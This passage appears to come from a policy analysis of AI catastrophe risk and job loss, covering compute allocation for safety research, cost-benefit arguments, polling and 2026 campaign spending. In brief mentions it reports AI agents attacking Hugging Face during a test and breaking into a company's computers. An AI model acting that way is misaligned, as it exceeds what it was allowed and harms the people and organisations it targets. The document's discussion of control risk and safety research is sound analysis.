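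Other economists also reach high figures. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a risk as low as Yann LeCun estimates. Their figure assumes that the money would remove the danger completely, so it measures what safety would be worth if people could buy it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to people in the distant future.

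All these figures are for whole societies. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, and nobody knows how to spend that much well on AI safety. Like the two companies in the example, a company that did the same calculation would count only its own losses and reach a much lower figure. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Dividing up the chips

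*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a second model, of how one company should divide its compute. At full speed, the company gives 50% to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It again takes 18 months to get from automating machine learning engineering to building AI that outperforms the best human scientists, while its total compute doubles every six months.

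The danger is a permanent loss of control, which could come from operating a powerful model or from training a more powerful one. A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), compares these to the dangers of climbing a mountain. Operating a model is dangerous each day, like staying at high altitude, and training a more powerful one is dangerous at each step, like climbing further. Safety research makes both less dangerous from then on.

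Gan assumes that extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the company has to quadruple its safety compute to double the other half. A regulator then looks for the safest division of compute in which customers lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months and no advance arrives more than a year late.

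| How the company divides its compute | If full speed means a 75% risk | If full speed means a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% for safety | 75% | 25% |
| Extra safety compute, mostly early on | 51% | 14% |

In the best plan that takes compute only from customers, the company starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and gradually returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Customers would lose about as much if safety stayed at a steady 15%, but the risk would be 58% rather than 51%. Early research helps more because it makes every later model safer. Customers also lose less from early research, because models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

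The plan cuts the total danger over the period by about half in both columns. The starting risk therefore hardly affects how the company should divide its compute, but it greatly affects whether the result is good enough. Many people would accept slower service to cut a 25% risk of catastrophe to 14%, but few would call a technology safe if it had a 14% chance of permanently escaping human control. If the danger continues after the 18 months, devoting a constant share of compute to safety, chosen within the same limits, leaves the risk at 99%.

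Gan calls the figures illustrative. The 75% and the judgement that strict safety rules could cut it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan uses them to work out how much safety research achieves. If the research achieves less than he calculates, the plan will also achieve less. His model is therefore more useful for deciding when to do safety work than for showing how safe the result would be.

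He also asks where the compute for safety should come from. If a company already uses more than about 64% of its compute for capabilities research, it loses less by slowing that research than by cutting other uses. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That share includes free users and safety work, so Gan can't be sure that capabilities research takes more than 64%, but he thinks Anthropic should take extra safety compute from it.

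### The case for less safety work

Delaying AI can lead to more deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Slower economic growth would also keep people poor for longer. Fear of accidents has led to deaths before by helping to keep coal plants running in place of nuclear ones. Coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have.

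In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI makes people live longer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* summarizes other research which found that faster technological progress can bring safety sooner. If the present stage of AI is dangerous, people may be safer passing through it quickly. In Gan's model, this is true in one case. If safety research teaches the company nothing, slowing down only adds to the danger.

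A company that slows down may also let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so a one-year American pause could use up the whole lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to copy or steal from. If so, America would lose less of its lead, but it might still fall behind.

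Finally, the risks may be overstated. No AI system has caused anything close to a catastrophe, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The 75%, the 25% and the survey medians are all opinions. If the true risk is one in a thousand, then by Jones's reasoning extra spending to prevent catastrophe isn't worth the cost, and companies that hold back useful models for that purpose are already giving safety too much attention. They would still fix ordinary faults because their customers insist on it.

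These are good reasons not to slow down without a plan for the extra time. But the argument from lives lost also implies that a small reduction in risk would justify a delay. If a year's delay led to 6 million deaths, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed all 8 billion or more people by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, the delay is narrowly worthwhile when the risk is 1%, but not when it is 0.1%. A delay also postpones most of AI's benefits rather than cancelling them. An extension of Jones's earlier model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

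How much safety work is enough depends mostly on how large the risk is and how much further work would reduce it. People who put the risk at 5% or more have good grounds for wanting much more safety work than companies do now, as long as somebody can do it well, but people who put it near 0.1% don't. Whatever the right amount is, a company that races its rivals and bears only part of the harm will probably do less.

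### Could these methods work for job loss?

A fixed share of compute or research spending would be a poor way to deal with job loss. Studying the labour market takes little compute, and displaced workers mostly need income and new jobs, which research can't provide. A share of revenue would make more sense, but that is a tax, and its rate should depend on how many people need help.

Cost-benefit analysis works better for job loss than for human extinction, because economists know more about unemployment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI puts another 8.5 million Americans out of work for three years, and that each would have earned $50,000 a year. They would lose about $1.3 trillion in wages, so the expected loss is about $130 billion. A programme that prevented a tenth of that expected loss would be worth up to $13 billion. Economists could replace many of these guesses with evidence.

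However, unlike lost lives, lost wages are partly a gain to other people. When an office replaces its clerks with an AI accountant, its owners keep some of the money and its clients may pay lower fees. Weighing the clerks' loss against these gains requires a political judgement about how much more a dollar matters to a clerk without a job than to a shareholder.

Gan's model counts AI services to customers as a benefit, but those same services displace the clerks. The model would need a new measure of harm before it could determine how much effort to put into job loss. Its lesson about timing may still apply. If a government modernises its benefits offices before mass layoffs begin, every later wave of displaced workers gets help sooner. Pacing could give the government more time to do this, though Amodei's five principles don't require anyone to use the time that way.

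## Does attention to one kind of harm reduce attention to the other?

A legislator who spends a morning on rogue AI agents can't spend it on unemployment insurance. People who care most about one kind of harm therefore often see the other as competing for attention. Some say talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is doing now, including to workers. Others say a broad definition of safety weakens support for preventing catastrophe.

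### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A UK House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Albergotti made the same complaint about economic disruption in September 2026.

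People who think attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other usually argue that money, talent and officials' time are limited. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes critics' complaint that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students, getting sympathisers into influential positions and shaping how governments respond to AI. Some of the people accused of this deny having more resources.

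Another explanation is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step, arguing that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and that more investment needn't stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people worry less about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms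 or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average ratings:

| What people rated | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
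|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi planned 69 tests. Three or four would look significant by luck alone, so they corrected for this, and only the two changes in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained significant. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The simple average of that result and June's is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction effect is probably small.

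Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe, regardless of which headlines they had read. Their main worries included job loss, bias and misinformation.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result and advises people to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. That advice goes too far, because a committee can't hold hearings on every danger, even if survey respondents rate them all ten out of ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The experiments also measured opinions after a few headlines, not after years of news coverage.

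There is much less evidence about institutions. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and some other topics from the second *International AI Safety Report*, which looks like a case of one concern displacing others, but they kept job loss. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a new American body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but not on employment. Nobody knows whether the body's members would have worked on jobs if they had been less worried about catastrophe.

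Anthropic talks about catastrophe more than the other companies do, and it has also promised $200 million for economic research. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from job loss, although we can't infer from one company how managers elsewhere divide their time.

### Does a broad definition dilute support?

In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (March 2024) argued that putting every drawback of AI under one label exposes all of them to partisan fights. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade. Yudkowsky wants the work of keeping AI from killing everyone to have a different name from the work of making banks' AI lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also wanted people to name the specific danger they meant.

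Someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti that if "safety" covers content moderation as well as bioweapons, conservatives may dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were broadening the word to stop work on preventing extinction, but he offered no evidence of that motive.

Alondra Nelson replied that academic researchers and the companies' trust and safety teams had defined safety broadly when they established the field, and that the British government then tried to narrow the definition. She added that many of the wider issues, such as young people's mental health and the use of algorithms to monitor workers, have some support in both parties. Her history is too simple, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a narrow definition in 2016. But her point about the two parties matters more here, because broadening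 the term loses little support if both parties care about the issues it adds.

Events since then partly support Albergotti's warning. In 2025 both the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and Britain said its institute would not focus on the disputed topics of bias and freedom of speech. However, work on catastrophic harm continued, with both institutes still testing models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities.

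Defining safety narrowly may not keep politics out of it. Even a narrow definition would include extinction, and concern about that has come to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. The figures are now 61% and 44%.

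Members of Congress are less divided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated them from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on five topics. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Protecting workers is popular in both parties, so the dilution argument is weaker when applied to job loss than to bias and diversity, which were the examples in 2024. The remedies are more likely to cause conflict, because a tax on AI companies or a public jobs programme would divide Congress much faster than job loss itself does.

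### Which harm does the public care about more?

Americans consider job loss and loss of control over AI about equally important. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

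Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to reporters about the poll, said his main concern was people losing their jobs, including him, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

The pollsters asked about each priority separately, so people could call both very important. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made people choose between two other dangers, and 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

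By comparison, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. Someone with a secure job can still worry about other people's, so this doesn't show that people fear extinction more than unemployment.

The trend is more useful for testing whether worry about one harm reduces worry about the other. Workers' fear for their jobs rose by seven percentage points in the year to September 2026. Over the same year, warnings about catastrophe became much louder, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If fear of catastrophe pushed out fear of job loss, we would expect fear of job loss to have fallen. Both may have risen because AI improved, but that still counts against the view that people can only worry about so much at once.

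### What the 2026 campaigns show

The midterm elections in November 2026 were the first in which groups for and against AI regulation both spent heavily. They spent mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, of which $44.4 million came from groups that want stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million.

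Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, which wants binding rules for frontier AI companies.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two other groups that attack politicians friendly to the AI industry targeted ten candidates in total, and all ten lost. These results don't show that safety wins votes, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night and nine of those ten candidates were Republicans. Public First's results are the best check because it backed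 candidates from both parties. If its cause had been winning votes, its Republicans should have done better.

A primary election avoids this problem because all the candidates belong to one party. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had little chance to vote against it.

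Much of the advertising didn't mention AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A vote won by such an advert isn't evidence of what the voter thinks about AI.

*The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, found Democratic adverts about technology in 136 races. The adverts most often linked the industry and its data centres to the cost of living or to corruption. Fewer warned of AI's dangers. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

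Polling figures differ on how much AI mattered to voters. A Republican pollster said at a *Newsweek* webinar that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both figures could be right if the 1% is the share who named AI as their top issue and the exit poll let voters name as many issues as they liked. The 56% might also include people who are angry about a data centre near their home but don't care about job loss or rogue AI.

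None of these contests set job loss against loss of control, so we can't tell from them which wins more support. The Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed came closest to campaigning on the risk of catastrophe. He called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and wanted to ban superintelligent AI. He defeated his Republican opponent, but other Democrats won without saying anything of the kind. Mills also reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that voters weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing. He said they felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, which could describe fear of either job loss or loss of control over AI.

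Some campaigners already treat the two kinds of harm as one cause. Public First's arm that supports Democrats is called "Jobs and Democracy". Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups that targeted the industry's allies, gets money from both teachers' unions and AI workers.

### Which measures serve both concerns?

Bristow and colleagues think the disagreement between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction is based partly on stereotypes. They find that both groups blame a lack of accountability and competition between companies, doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously, and support many of the same policies. Both also fear that flaws in today's AI will be harder to remove later.

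The main disagreement they identify is over how likely AI is to escape human control. One group expects this to become possible if development continues, and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the argument about resources follows from this, because any money spent on a danger that doesn't exist is wasted. The second view has become harder to defend since hundreds of AI agents broke into a real company's computers. The groups also differ in their values. One cares most about protecting the largest number of people, including future generations, and the other gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

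Disclosure would help with both job loss and loss of control. Suppose a company had to publish a test of whether its AI accountant could run an office's books for a month without help. A benefits office could learn from the result that clerks might soon need support. The result would also matter to people worried about control, because agents that work alone for a month are harder to supervise. Outside evaluators could check such tests, as long as their instructions covered employment as well as weapons and hacking. The public would probably support this, since 86% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

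Reducing present harms might also make catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse. For example, a government struggling with mass unemployment might find it harder to supervise AI companies or negotiate limits with other countries.

The two concerns begin to diverge over how companies should slow down. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But a company can slow its research or its sales, and each protects different people.

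| Measure | Effect on job loss | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing tests of what new models can do | Earlier warning | Earlier warning |
| Having people check AI's work | Keeps some jobs | Helps if they really check |
| Slower deployment | Delays it | Little, if the company still uses the model itself |
| Slower capability research | Little for systems already on sale | Gives safety work time to catch up |
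| Making agents more reliable | May speed it up | Reduces the risk |
| Income support | Reduces the harm | Little direct effect |

If the maker of the AI accountant delayed its release by two years, the 10,000 clerks would keep their jobs longer. But the company could spend those two years using the system to build a more powerful one. Delaying sales also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. If the company instead released the AI accountant and stopped trying to improve it, there would be less danger of losing control of a future model, but offices would keep replacing clerks with the current one.

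Some measures would help with one harm and make the other worse. For example, the AI Futures Project has proposed that a minimum share of compute go to serving customers. This would leave less compute for building stronger models, but it would also make AI cheaper and easier to get, including for offices that want to replace their clerks. A government that adopted such a rule to help keep AI under control would need to have support for displaced workers ready sooner.
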